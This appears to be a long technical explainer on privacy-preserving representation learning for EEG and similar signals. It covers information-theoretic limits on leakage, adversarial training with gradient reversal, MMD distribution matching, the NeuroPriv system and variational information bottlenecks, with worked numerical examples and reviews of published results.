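The last term is the information *U* gives about identity once the diagnosis is known. It cannot be negative, so I(U;T) ≤ I(U;S). The release therefore reveals at least as much about identity as about the disease, and a release with no identity leakage has no utility.

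If two of four people are ill, a device that sends only the correct diagnosis leaks exactly 1 bit about identity, raising an attacker's chance of naming the right person from one in four to one in two. In a list of 1,000 people, half of them ill, the leak is still 1 bit, but the chance rises only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. This unavoidable leak is small compared with the roughly 10 bits needed to single out one person in that list, but a method that allows no identity leakage will destroy the diagnosis.

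### A task partly correlated with the attribute

Many cases fall between these extremes. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and 80% of the men but only 20% of the women have some diagnosis. The task *T* is to detect the diagnosis, and the sensitive attribute *S* is sex. Half the people have the diagnosis, and guessing it from sex alone is right 80% of the time, so I(S;T) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

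A limit on the release follows in two steps. Adding *U* to *T* cannot reduce what the pair says about *S*, so

I(S;T) ≤ I(S;T,U) = I(S;U) + I(S;T|U).

The last term cannot exceed the uncertainty about *T* that remains after seeing *U*, so I(S;T|U) ≤ H(T|U). Rearranging gives

I(U;S) ≥ I(S;T) − H(T|U).

If the release *U* determines the diagnosis completely, H(T|U) is zero and *U* must leak at least 0.278 bits about sex. For *U* to leak nothing about sex, H(T|U) must be at least 0.278 bits, so the utility is at most 1 − 0.278 = 0.722 bits.

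The true cap is much lower. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, found the exact optimum for two yes-or-no labels that the signal determines without error. With no leakage, the highest possible utility is

H(T) − Δ · H(S),

where Δ is the difference between the two groups' rates of *T*. Here Δ is 0.6, so the best private release carries 0.4 bits about the diagnosis.

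One rule that reaches this optimum has three outputs: "ill", "healthy" and "no answer". The device always reports the result for healthy men and ill women. It reports the result for a randomly chosen quarter of ill men and of healthy women, and gives no answer for the others. Among both men and women, 20% then receive "ill", 20% receive "healthy" and 60% receive no answer, so sex cannot be inferred from the output. Every answer given is correct, and if the service guesses for the remaining patients, it is right 70% of the time overall.

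The same calculation gives the following limits for other degrees of agreement between diagnosis and sex. In each row, both labels are balanced and can be read from the signal without error.

| How often *T* and *S* match | Leakage if the task is kept in full | Attacker's accuracy | Utility with no leakage | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 50% | 1 bit | 100% |
| 60% | 0.029 bits | 60% | 0.8 bits | 90% |
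| 70% | 0.119 bits | 70% | 0.6 bits | 80% |
| 80% | 0.278 bits | 80% | 0.4 bits | 70% |
| 90% | 0.531 bits | 90% | 0.2 bits | 60% |
| 100% | 1 bit | 100% | 0 bits | 50% |

Perfect privacy looks like a poor trade-off in bits when the task label and the sensitive attribute are only weakly correlated. If they agree 60% of the time, preventing a leak of 0.029 bits removes 0.2 bits of utility. The trade-off looks even in accuracy, because the task and the attacker each lose 10 percentage points. The right comparison depends on what the user fears, and reporting the trade-off in only one of these units can mislead.

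Zhao and colleagues show that a device can also switch at random between two release rules to get any weighted average of their utility and leakage. In the 80% case, using the full release half the time and the private release the other half gives 0.7 bits of utility and 0.139 bits of leakage.

### Lower bounds on error

Many removal methods train the encoder against an adversary, a classifier that tries to predict *S* from the representation. Most known limits on this approach come from fairness research, where *S* is a social group and the goal is to make predictions independent of it. They apply to any encoder, however it was trained.

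Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if predictions are independent of *S*, the error rates in the two groups add up to at least Δ. Within a group, the error rate is at least the gap between the true rate of the diagnosis and the rate at which the classifier predicts it. Independence means the classifier predicts the diagnosis at the same rate *r* for men and women. With true rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the two gaps are |0.8 − *r*| and |0.2 − *r*|, and their sum is at least 0.6 for any *r*. With equal numbers of men and women, the average error is therefore at least 30%, and the three-output rule achieves exactly 30%.

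The argument extends to imperfect removal. The attacker's advantage is how much more often the best attacker guesses "man" for men than for women. The two error rates add up to at least Δ minus this advantage. An advantage of 0.1, which means the attacker guesses sex correctly 55% of the time, lowers the minimum sum from 0.6 to 0.5.

*Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2019) derives a related bound for privacy. For the same example with no leakage, the two errors must sum to at least 0.139. This is correct but far below the 0.6 required by Zhao and Gordon's bound, so a claimed combination of privacy and accuracy could satisfy the weaker bound and still be impossible.

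The same study also gives a guarantee against attackers. If H(S|U) is the uncertainty about the attribute that remains after the release, any attacker without outside information about *S* is wrong at least

H(S|U) / (2 log<sub>2</sub>(6 / H(S|U)))

of the time. For a balanced attribute that the release hides completely, H(S|U) is 1 bit and the guaranteed error is 19%, although the true figure is 50%. The guarantee is therefore cautious when H(S|U) is known. In their experiments on census records and face photographs, however, the researchers had to substitute the loss of a trained adversary for H(S|U). That loss can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so a weak adversary can make the guarantee stronger than it should be.

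### Removing only what the task does not imply

For a fixed disease, a more reasonable aim is to hide everything about identity except what the diagnosis already gives away:

I(U;S|T) = 0.

With two ill and two healthy people, this means an attacker who knows someone is ill cannot tell which of the two ill people it is. Sending only the correct diagnosis meets the condition and keeps the full 1 bit of utility. Sending the true label also meets the condition for the partly correlated diagnosis, where it leaks 0.278 bits about sex but nothing further. A release that meets the condition leaks at most I(S;T) in total.

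*AutoTransfer* (Smedemark-Margulies, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calls this conditional censoring, and calls the stricter goal, I(U;S) = 0, marginal censoring. The paper sought classifiers that work on new people, using EEG, muscle signals and recordings from the surface of the brain, and it treated identity as a nuisance variable rather than as private information. It notes that marginal censoring conflicts with the task whenever people differ in how often each label occurs. In fairness research, a close counterpart to conditional censoring is equalized odds, which requires a classifier to have the same true and false positive rates in every group. Full independence can badly damage accuracy when the groups' base rates differ, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) explains, but equalized odds still permits a perfect classifier.

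Conditional removal is the stronger goal when the task is independent of identity, as in motor imagery, because I(U;S|T) = 0 then implies I(U;S) = 0, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose a decoder is right 90% of the time for one user and 60% for another, with its mistakes spread evenly over left and right. It outputs each side half the time for both users, so a single output carries no information about who is wearing the headset. An attacker who knows which movement the user was asked to imagine can see which outputs are mistakes, and then each output carries 0.09 bits about identity. A service that runs a calibration session knows the requested movement, so the conditional measure describes the risk.

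The condition I(U;S|T) = 0 can also fail to protect someone in a small dataset. If only one of the four people is ill, the diagnosis already identifies that person, so the encoder could release their whole recording and still satisfy the condition. The protection comes from other people who share the label, so it is weakest for rare diagnoses.

### Finite data and imperfect encoders

These limits assume that the joint distribution of signal, task and attribute is known. The solution methods of Rassouli and Gündüz and of Zhong and colleagues also work only if the signal takes a finite number of values, and the two worked examples above have only four. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proposes an erasure function that guarantees perfect removal under a similar assumption, but acknowledges that the distribution may be hard to estimate from few samples. A minute of EEG has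 thousands of continuous measurements, and many datasets include only a few dozen people.

With so few people, an encoder can also lose accuracy by removing a correlation that exists only in the sample. Suppose sex and diagnosis are unrelated in the population and a study recruits 20 people at random. In about one study in nine, the two labels will match in at least 14 people or in at most 6. An encoder trained to make its output independent of sex would treat this as a real correlation of 70% or more. According to the table above, removing it would lower accuracy on the training data by about 20 points. It is equally possible for a real correlation to be missing from the sample by chance.

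Leakage is hard to measure for a different reason. The loss of an adversary, in bits, gives a lower bound on the information in the release:

I(U;S) ≥ H(S) − loss.

Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues point out that the bound is tight only if the adversary's predictions are close to the true probabilities, so they recommend training a strong adversary until it stops improving. An adversary that performs at chance has a loss of about H(S), which makes the lower bound on leakage about zero. This can mean that the sensitive information was completely removed, or that the adversary was too simple or poorly trained. Zhao and Gordon similarly conclude that, because every adversary has limited capacity, an encoder that defeats one during training has achieved only approximate independence.

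The encoder may also fall short of the best available trade-off. Training a deep network is not a convex problem, and nothing guarantees that it finds the optimum. The researchers who derived the 0.4-bit limit, Zhao and colleagues, offer a test for such cases. An encoder is certainly suboptimal if

I(U;S) / I(S;T) + H(T|U) / (Δ · H(S)) > 1.

If an encoder for the partly correlated diagnosis keeps 0.6 bits about the task and leaks 0.2 bits about sex, the left side is 0.2/0.278 + 0.4/0.6, or about 1.39, so a better encoder exists. Switching at random between the two extreme releases would keep as much task information and leak only 0.093 bits. The test could show whether a disappointing result reflects an unavoidable conflict or a poor encoder, but it requires reliable estimates of mutual information. Zhao and colleagues' finite-sample guarantee covers releases with a limited number of discrete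 values, not an embedding of 200 continuous numbers like LaBraM's.

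## How does adversarial training remove a sensitive attribute?

The limits above describe the best that any encoder could do. Adversarial training searches for an encoder by training it together with an adversary, a second model that predicts the sensitive attribute from the encoder's output. Each time the adversary learns to use a pattern in that output, training changes the encoder to weaken the pattern.

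The method was developed to make a classifier trained on labelled examples of one kind, such as film reviews, work on unlabelled examples of another, such as book reviews. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes training the encoder so that a second classifier cannot predict which kind of example it received. The same procedure becomes a privacy method when the second classifier is trained to predict which person the data came from.

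### Encoder, task head and adversary

The encoder turns a signal into a representation *U*. A task head predicts the task label *T* from *U*, and the adversary predicts the sensitive attribute *S* from the same *U*. Both have a cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. The training objective is

min<sub>encoder, task head</sub> max<sub>adversary</sub> (L<sub>task</sub> − λ · L<sub>adv</sub>).

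The adversary maximises this expression by making its own loss L<sub>adv</sub> small, while the encoder minimises it by keeping the task loss small and L<sub>adv</sub> large. The weight λ sets how much hiding *S* matters compared with doing the task. At λ = 0, the encoder trains as if there were no adversary.

One way to run this contest is to alternate. For each batch of EEG windows, the program in *Exploiting Multiple EEG Data Domains with Adversarial Learning* (Bethge, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2022) does the following:

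1. It computes the representations.
2. It updates the adversary to lower L<sub>adv</sub>, leaving the encoder alone.
3. It updates the encoder and task head to lower L<sub>task</sub> − λL<sub>adv</sub>, leaving the adversary alone.

Ganin and colleagues do it all in one pass with a gradient reversal layer. A neural network learns by sending a gradient backwards from the loss, which shows how each parameter should change. The reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It leaves the representation unchanged on the way forward and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. The adversary's own parameters therefore receive the normal gradient and improve, while the encoder's parameters θ move in the direction that makes the adversary worse:

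θ ← θ − μ (∂L<sub>task</sub>/∂θ − λ · ∂L<sub>adv</sub>/∂θ),

where μ is the step size. With a plus sign in place of the second minus, the encoder would make the attribute easier to read. After training, the developer discards the adversary.

### One update in numbers

Suppose two people, A and B, imagine left and right movements equally often. The encoder receives two features. The first, *x*<sub>1</sub>, is +1 for left and −1 for right, and the second, *x*<sub>2</sub>, is +1 for A and −1 for B. The encoder outputs a single number,

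*u* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>,

and both weights start at 1. The task head gives "left" the probability σ(*au*) and the adversary gives "A" the probability σ(*bu*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) and both *a* and *b* start at 1.

Averaged over the four equally common recordings, the gradients are:

| | With respect to *w*<sub>1</sub> (movement) | With respect to *w*<sub>2</sub> (person) |
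|---|---|---|
| Task loss | −0.31 | +0.19 |
| Adversary's loss | +0.19 | −0.31 |

With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.5, the encoder's weights become

*w*<sub>1</sub> = 1 − 0.5 × (−0.31 − 0.19) = 1.25,

*w*<sub>2</sub> = 1 − 0.5 × (0.19 + 0.31) = 0.75.

The task gradient alone would have lowered *w*<sub>2</sub> only to 0.90. In the same step, *a* and *b* both rise to 1.06, because each classifier gets better at predicting from the old representation.

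| Recording | *u* before | *u* after |
|---|---|---|
| Left, A | 2 | 2 |
| Left, B | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right, A | 0 | −0.5 |
| Right, B | −2 | −2 |

Before the update, the task head and the adversary are each right 75% of the time, if we count *u* = 0 as a coin flip. After the update, the task head is always right, and the adversary is right 50% of the time, which is chance.

The update has made the leak worse, although it looks like a complete success. Before the update, A and B shared the value 0, which hid the person's identity in half the recordings. Now all four values of *u* are different, so anyone who knows that 2 and −0.5 mean A and that 0.5 and −2 mean B can identify the person without error. The adversary cannot detect this pattern because it can only split the number line at zero.

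### Why the adversary's loss is only a lower bound

The example is an extreme case of a general problem. Let *p*(*s*|*u*) be the true probability of each attribute value given the representation, and let *q*(*s*|*u*) be the adversary's estimate. The adversary's average loss then has two parts:

L<sub>adv</sub> = H(S|U) + D.

The first is the uncertainty about *S* that really remains. The second, D, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between *p* and *q*. It measures the adversary's error, and it is never negative. Since I(U;S) = H(S) − H(S|U), this gives the lower bound introduced earlier, with D as the gap:

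I(U;S) = H(S) − L<sub>adv</sub> + D ≥ H(S) − L<sub>adv</sub>.

| Bits | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary's loss | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Lower bound on leakage | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| True leakage | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An encoder can raise the adversary's loss in two ways, which the objective rewards equally. It can remove information about *S*, which increases H(S|U), or it can keep the information but rearrange it so that this particular adversary predicts *S* wrongly, which increases D.

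Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus (2018) derive the adversarial objective from this bound in *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders*. But Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) point out in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* that limiting leakage requires an upper bound, which an imperfect adversary does not provide. A weak adversary may also give the encoder misleading gradients. In Moyer and colleagues' experiments on census data, classifiers trained afterwards easily predicted an attribute that the original adversary could not.

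The adversary's loss also has no upper bound, and it becomes very large when the adversary gives the correct answer a probability near zero. Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021) warn in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations* that the objective can degenerate in this way as λ grows. A confidently wrong classifier is still informative, because if it names the wrong one of two people every time, an attacker can reverse its answers.

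Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, illustrate the problem with three classes. Suppose the first class is correct and the adversary gives the classes probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50. Its loss is the same as if it had given each class 0.33, although only the even split is uninformative. They therefore reward the encoder for making the adversary's output uniform, rather than for lowering the probability of the correct class. In a test on photographs of 38 faces lit from five directions, the standard and new versions both identified the face 89% of the time. A newly trained attacker recovered the lighting direction from 57% of the standard version's representations and 40% of the new version's (random guessing would give 20%). The new objective still depends on the adversary's strength, because a weak adversary can produce a uniform output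 when a stronger one would not.

The adversary must also receive exactly what the device will release. *Explaining Deep EEG Emotion Classifiers with Central Counterfactuals* (2026) trains an emotion classifier against an adversary that distinguishes 22 people. The adversary receives one summary embedding per window, not the longer sequence it is computed from. The paper therefore states that its objective does not make the full sequence independent of identity.

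### Unstable training

In the numerical example, the ideal encoder has *w*<sub>2</sub> = 0, so that *u* depends only on the movement and contains no information about the person. Three more updates bring *w*<sub>2</sub> almost to 0, but the adversary's weight *b* is still 0.66, so the gradient keeps moving *w*<sub>2</sub> in the same direction. The next update takes *w*<sub>2</sub> to −0.17, and the person can be recovered from *u* again. *w*<sub>2</sub> starts to move back only after *b* changes sign, a few steps later.

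Roy and Boddeti found a more persistent form of this problem in a three-weight model of the same kind. When they held the task head's weight at zero, the encoder and adversary weights circled the solution without reaching it. With the uniform-output objective, the weights converged.

Moyer and colleagues suggest training the adversary for longer, so that its gradient comes closer to that of the best possible adversary. A single unusual recording can also produce a gradient large enough to disrupt the encoder's training, so some researchers cap the size of the adversary's gradient. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020) describes this method for speech synthesis.

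### An adversarial autoencoder for EEG

*Transfer Learning in Brain-Computer Interfaces with Adversarial Variational Autoencoders* (Özdenizci, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the approach to brain-computer interfaces. A new user normally has to spend time calibrating such an interface. The researchers wanted to avoid this calibration rather than protect privacy, and they hoped that features free of personal differences would work on a new user immediately.

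The experiment used a public dataset in which people imagined moving their left or right hand. Excluding six of the 109 participants for irregular timing left 103 people with 45 trials each. The researchers set aside 13 people as new users and trained on the other 90. The encoder compressed two seconds of EEG from 64 channels, or 20,480 measurements, into 100 numbers.

Instead of a task head, the system had a decoder that rebuilt the EEG from those 100 numbers. Its loss was

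reconstruction error + D<sub>KL</sub> − λ · L<sub>adv</sub>,

where D<sub>KL</sub> keeps the distribution of representations close to a standard bell curve. The program updated the autoencoder and the adversary alternately, with λ = 1 throughout.

The decoder also received the person's identity as an input. An accurate EEG reconstruction has to include the person's own brain rhythms and other peculiarities. Without the identity input, the decoder would have to get that information from the representation, so reducing the reconstruction error would conflict with hiding identity from the adversary. When the decoder is given the identity, the encoder can leave it out without making the reconstruction worse. Only the decoder needs this input, so a device that runs the encoder does not need the wearer's identity.

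Wang and colleagues had tested the same idea on images of handwritten digits, with the digit as the attribute to remove. In an ordinary autoencoder, a classifier recovered the digit from the representation 97.1% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 84.1% when the decoder received the digit as an input, and to 75.1% when both the encoder and decoder did. In theory, the conditioned autoencoder should produce a representation independent of the digit, but imperfect networks and training leave much of the digit information in it. Adding an adversary brought the classifier's accuracy close to chance with little damage to the model of the images, but badly degraded that model when the decoder did not receive the digit.

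The EEG study compared three corresponding variants, plus an ordinary convolutional network trained directly on the movement labels.

| Variant | Adversary's accuracy, training data | Adversary's accuracy, validation data | Left or right, 13 new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder receives identity, with adversary | 0.48 | 0.13 | 63.8% |
| Decoder receives identity, no adversarial pressure | 0.56 | 0.15 | 61.2% |
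| Decoder does not receive identity, with adversary | 0.68 | 0.21 | 56.9% |
| Ordinary network | – | – | 59.8% |
| Chance | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |

For the variant without adversarial pressure, Özdenizci and colleagues still trained an adversary to measure leakage, but kept its gradient away from the encoder.

The variant that combined adversarial pressure with giving the decoder the identity leaked least. On the training data, the adversary's accuracy was 8 percentage points higher without adversarial pressure, and 20 points higher when the decoder did not receive the identity. Even with both measures, the adversary identified the person in 13% of validation trials, about 12 times chance. These scores come from the adversaries used in training, so the true leakage could be higher.

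The gain on new people is uncertain. With 585 trials from 13 people, each average has a sampling error of about two percentage points, even before accounting for differences between people. The adversary alone also doesn't explain the 4-point advantage over the ordinary network, because 1.4 points of it appeared without adversarial pressure.

*A Survey on Deep Learning-Based Short/Zero-Calibration Approaches for EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces* criticises the design for learning the representation and the movement classifier separately. The encoder was trained without movement labels, so its training did not favour movement information over anything else that helped to rebuild the signal. Replacing the decoder with a task head, as in the objective at the start of this section, corrects this.

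### Choosing λ

Developers can hide any attribute they have labels for. *Adversarial Feature Learning in Brain Interfacing* (2019) applied the scheme to drowsiness. In *Adversarial Deep Learning in EEG Biometrics* (Özdenizci, Wang and colleagues, 2019), identity was the task and the recording day was the attribute to remove. The data came from ten people recorded on three days, and the model was trained on two days' recordings and tested on the third's. The results for one choice of test day show the effect of λ.

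| λ | Person, validation data | Recording day, adversary | Person, new day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.9% | 78.9% | 63.2% |
| 0.005 | 98.4% | 63.7% | 69.1% |
| 0.01 | 98.4% | 58.7% | 69.2% |
| 0.02 | 98.1% | 56.0% | 68.7% |
| 0.05 | 97.8% | 53.5% | 67.6% |
| 0.2 | 97.1% | 53.1% | 66.4% |
| Chance | 10% | 50% | 10% |

A small λ removed much of the information about the recording day and improved recognition on a new day by 6 points. Larger values removed slightly more information but reduced the improvement. Özdenizci and colleagues recommend increasing λ while the adversary's validation accuracy falls, and stopping before task accuracy drops. Here that gives a λ of about 0.01 or 0.02.

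A λ that works well in one system is little help in choosing λ for another, because the right value depends on the size of the losses it balances. An error summed over thousands of EEG measurements is on a different scale from the loss of a ten-way classifier. The 2018 autoencoder used λ = 1, and Ganin and colleagues used λ = 6 in a toy problem.

The rule also has the same weakness as the lower bound, because the adversary's accuracy can fall while the information remains. Bethge and colleagues pooled four emotion datasets and trained an encoder to hide which dataset a window came from. As a second check, they fitted a separate simple classifier to the current representations after every pass through the data. Its accuracy also fell during training when λ was large. Emotion recognition stayed about the same at moderate values of λ and declined at high ones.

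### NeuroPriv

Gomasta and colleagues designed NeuroPriv for the headset that distinguishes rest from mental arithmetic. It starts from the same 17 features and adds the product of every pair, which makes 17 + 136 = 153 inputs. The encoder compresses these into the representation that the headset releases. A task head predicts rest or arithmetic, and three adversaries behind gradient reversal layers predict sex, age group and identity. Each adversary has its own weight:

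L<sub>task</sub> − λ<sub>sex</sub>L<sub>sex</sub> − λ<sub>age</sub>L<sub>age</sub> − λ<sub>identity</sub>L<sub>identity</sub>.

After training, the researchers discarded the three adversaries. Each leakage score comes from the best of three new attackers: a support vector machine, a random forest and gradient boosting.

They also tried two simpler defences. One adds random noise of equal strength to all 17 standardised features. The other ranks the features by how much they reveal, using the F-value, which compares the variation between classes with the variation within them, and replaces the most revealing features with their average values. Absolute theta power was the most revealing feature for sex, relative beta power for age and absolute beta power for identity, so deleting one or two features could not hide all three attributes.

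The experiments with noise and masking used the second partition of the data, so their results can be compared only with the results for the original features on that partition.

| Balanced accuracy | Task | Sex | Age group | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First partition: original features | 0.788 | 0.858 | 0.789 | 0.692 |
| First partition: NeuroPriv | 0.781 | 0.563 | 0.467 | 0.206 |
| Second partition: original features | 0.608 | 0.691 | 0.322 | 0.718 |
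| Second partition: noise (standard deviation 0.30) | 0.602 | 0.633 | 0.415 | 0.594 |
| Second partition: eight features masked | 0.608 | 0.664 | 0.363 | 0.518 |
| Chance | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.028 |

NeuroPriv removed 82% of the attackers' advantage over chance for sex, 71% for age and 73% for identity, while task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Masking removed 29% of the advantage for identity and 14% for sex, while noise removed 18% for identity and 30% for sex. The second partition had no age leak to remove, because attackers scored just below chance on the original features. The higher age scores under noise and masking are therefore only weak evidence that these defences expose age.

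The small drop in task performance fits the theory, because every participant both rested and did arithmetic, so identity carries almost no information about the task. Lin and colleagues similarly erased identity from other embeddings of the same recordings without losing accuracy.

The three reductions may not be independent. If the attackers predicting sex and age relied partly on recognising individuals from their training data, hiding identity would lower all three scores.

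The comparison with the simpler defences is incomplete. The original features scored only 0.608 on the task in the second partition, so there was much less task accuracy for noise and masking to reduce. Gomasta and colleagues also report NeuroPriv at a single setting, without the values of λ, so it is unclear how much further leakage could fall and how much task accuracy would be lost as a result.

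### Matching distributions without an adversary

If a representation is independent of identity, its values have the same distribution for every person. A developer can therefore measure the difference between people's distributions directly and add that measurement to the encoder's loss. The usual measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two groups, with *u* and *u*′ drawn from one and *v* and *v*′ from the other,

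MMD² = E[*k*(*u*, *u*′)] + E[*k*(*v*, *v*′)] − 2E[*k*(*u*, *v*)],

*k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖² / 2σ²).

The function *k* is near 1 for two similar representations and near 0 for distant ones, and σ sets how close two representations must be to count as similar. MMD² is the average similarity within the groups minus the average similarity between them, so it is zero when the two distributions are identical.

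In the example with A and B, with σ = 1, MMD² fell from 0.50 before the first update to 0.42 after it. MMD² therefore still shows a large difference between the two people when the adversary does no better than chance. However, it does not measure leakage in bits, since it fell slightly while the true leakage doubled.

MMD doesn't train two networks against each other, so it avoids the risk that they keep reacting to each other without converging. But the program must estimate MMD from small batches, and a badly chosen σ makes it insensitive to real differences. It also compares only two groups at a time, and 36 people form 630 pairs. Wang and colleagues prefer an adversary partly because an earlier MMD method did not extend easily to attributes with many values.

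*Domain-Invariant Representation Learning from EEG with Private Encoders* (Bethge, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2022) used MMD to hide which of four emotion datasets an EEG window came from. Each dataset had its own encoder, and all four shared one emotion classifier. At each training step, MMD compared four randomly chosen pairs of datasets. Its weight stayed at zero until the fifth pass through the data, then rose until it reached 16.25 on the seventieth, so that the encoders could learn something about emotion first. The paper then tested whether a linear classifier could still identify the dataset.

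| Method | Emotion (chance 33%) | Dataset (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encoders and classifiers, no matching | 51.9% | 99.9% |
| One shared encoder, no adversary | 40.3% | 60.1% |
| One shared encoder with an adversary | 39.8% | 66.2% |
| Separate encoders with MMD | 47.7% | 82.8% |
| Separate encoders with MMD and adaptive normalisation | 49.1% | 52.8% |

MMD alone left more leakage than the adversary did. The experiment does not show which penalty is better, because the MMD systems had a separate encoder for each dataset and the adversarial system had one for all four. The shared encoder also did no better with the adversary than without it, which suggests that the adversary was poorly tuned or too weak.

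Adaptive normalisation, which rescales each batch using that batch's own mean and spread, gave the largest improvement. It lowered the attacker's accuracy by 30 points, though the attacker was still right about twice as often as chance. Because each encoder handles only one dataset, this rescaling removes differences in average level and scale between the datasets.

Some recent systems combine an adversary with a direct penalty on distances. The survey *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) describes one that adds a loss based on the centre of each class. The adversary aligns people's overall distributions, and the added loss aligns them within each task label, which is closer to the conditional goal I(U;S|T) = 0.

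## What does an information bottleneck remove?

An information bottleneck limits how much information the representation carries about the signal as a whole, so the encoder has to drop information that contributes little to the task. It needs labels only for the task, whereas an adversary or an MMD penalty needs labels for the attribute to hide and leaves other attributes unprotected. A bottleneck can therefore protect attributes that the developer never thought of, but it gives the developer no control over which information is removed.

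### A limit on all information

For a signal *X*, a task label *T* and a representation *U*, the bottleneck objective is

max I(U;T) − β · I(X;U).

The weight β is the penalty on each bit of I(X;U). At β = 0, releasing the whole signal is as good as any other choice. At higher values, a piece of information is worth keeping only if it adds more to I(U;T) than β times what it adds to I(X;U).

Neither quantity can be computed directly for a deep network. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, made the objective trainable with a noisy encoder. For each coordinate of the representation, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The program then draws

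*u* = μ + σε,

where ε is a fresh random number from a standard bell curve. The loss for one recording with task label *t* is

−ln *q*(*t*|*u*) + β · D<sub>KL</sub>,

D<sub>KL</sub> = ½ Σ<sub>i</sub> (μ<sub>i</sub>² + σ<sub>i</sub>² − 1 − ln σ<sub>i</sub>²).

The first term is the task head's cross-entropy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of values this recording could produce and a standard bell curve. The divergence is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. All recordings then produce random noise from the same distribution, so *U* carries no information about the recording.

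Suppose one coordinate has a mean of +1 for person A and −1 for person B, with a standard deviation of 0.5. It carries about 0.91 bits of information on who is wearing the headset, and its penalty is 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. If the task head doesn't use this coordinate, the encoder can lower the loss by moving both means to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. This erases the identity information without using any identity labels.

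Averaged over all recordings, the penalty is

E[D<sub>KL</sub>] = I(X;U) + D<sub>KL</sub>(*p*(*u*) ‖ *r*(*u*)),

where *p*(*u*) is the overall distribution of representations and *r*(*u*) is the standard bell curve. The last term is never negative, so the penalty is at least I(X;U). Since the encoder computes *U* from *X* alone, *U* cannot carry more information about an attribute *S* than about the signal. Together these facts give

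I(U;S) ≤ I(X;U) ≤ E[D<sub>KL</sub>].

An adversary's loss gives only a lower bound on leakage, whereas the bottleneck gives an upper bound that holds against every attacker and, as *Deep Privacy Funnel Model* (2024) points out, for every attribute of the signal at once.

The bound is usually too loose to guarantee much. It cannot fall below the information the task needs, because I(X;U) is at least I(U;T), and in practice it is much higher. Alemi and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, where it lowered the error rate from 1.38% for an ordinary network to 1.13%. The best results came with a bound of roughly 10 to 100 bits, although identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits. Identifying one of the 36 people in the headset dataset takes 5.17 bits, so a bound of 10 bits would not rule out identifying all of them perfectly.

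### Sensitive information that helps the task

In the earlier example, 80% of men and 20% of women have the diagnosis. Suppose the signal contains the person's sex and a marker that matches the diagnosis 90% of the time in both sexes. The encoder can release the marker alone or together with the person's sex.

| Release | Bits about the diagnosis | Bits about the signal | Bits about sex |
|---|---|---|---|
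| Marker | 0.531 | 1 | 0.173 |
| Marker and sex | 0.636 | 1.827 | 1 |

Including sex adds 0.105 bits about the diagnosis and 0.827 bits about the signal. Including it therefore improves the objective whenever β is below 0.105/0.827, or about 0.13. If sex were unrelated to both the diagnosis and the marker, including it would add no information about the diagnosis, and leaving it out would improve the objective for any positive β.

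An attribute can help the task even when it carries no information about the task label by itself. In motor imagery, for example, the same imagined movement can produce different EEG patterns in different people. The wearer's identity may then help the task head classify the pattern, in which case training favors an encoder that keeps identity.

In *Variational Leakage*, Atashin, Razeghi and colleagues (2021) tested the bottleneck against an attacker who wants an attribute unknown to the developer. They used 70,000 handwritten digits coloured red, green or blue, and about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. After training each encoder, they froze it and trained a new attacker on its output.

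For the digits, the task was to name the digit, and the attacker tried to infer its colour, which was unrelated to the digit. Raising β lowered the leakage without lowering task accuracy. For the photographs, the attributes, such as sex and heavy make-up, were correlated. Leakage again fell as β rose, and it fell further when the representation had fewer dimensions. Atashin and colleagues also expect more leakage from tasks with more classes, because the representation has to preserve finer distinctions between signals.

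### A separate price for leakage

A developer who knows which attribute to hide can add a term for it. Razeghi, Calmon and colleagues (2022), in *Bottlenecks CLUB*, call the result the complexity-leakage-utility bottleneck:

max I(U;T) − β · I(X;U) − α · I(U;S).

The leakage term adds a penalty of α for each bit of information about the attribute, on top of the β applied to every bit. In the diagnosis example with β = 0.05 and no leakage term, releasing both the marker and sex scores 0.545, and releasing the marker alone scores 0.481. With α = 0.2, the scores become 0.345 and 0.446, so leaving sex out now scores higher. The marker still reveals 0.173 bits about sex, because it is correlated with the diagnosis.

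To train this version, Razeghi and colleagues need an upper bound on I(U;S) that is tighter than the general one. They start from the identity

I(U;S) = I(X;U) − I(X;U|S).

The last term is what *U* tells about the signal to someone who already knows *S*. A decoder that receives both *U* and *S* and tries to rebuild *X* gives an estimate of it. The result is

I(U;S) ≤ E[D<sub>KL</sub>] + reconstruction loss − H(X|S).

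The encoder cannot change H(X|S), so it can lower the bound only through the first two terms. The EEG autoencoder of Özdenizci and colleagues combined the same two terms with an adversary. Its decoder received the person's identity so that the encoder could leave it out.

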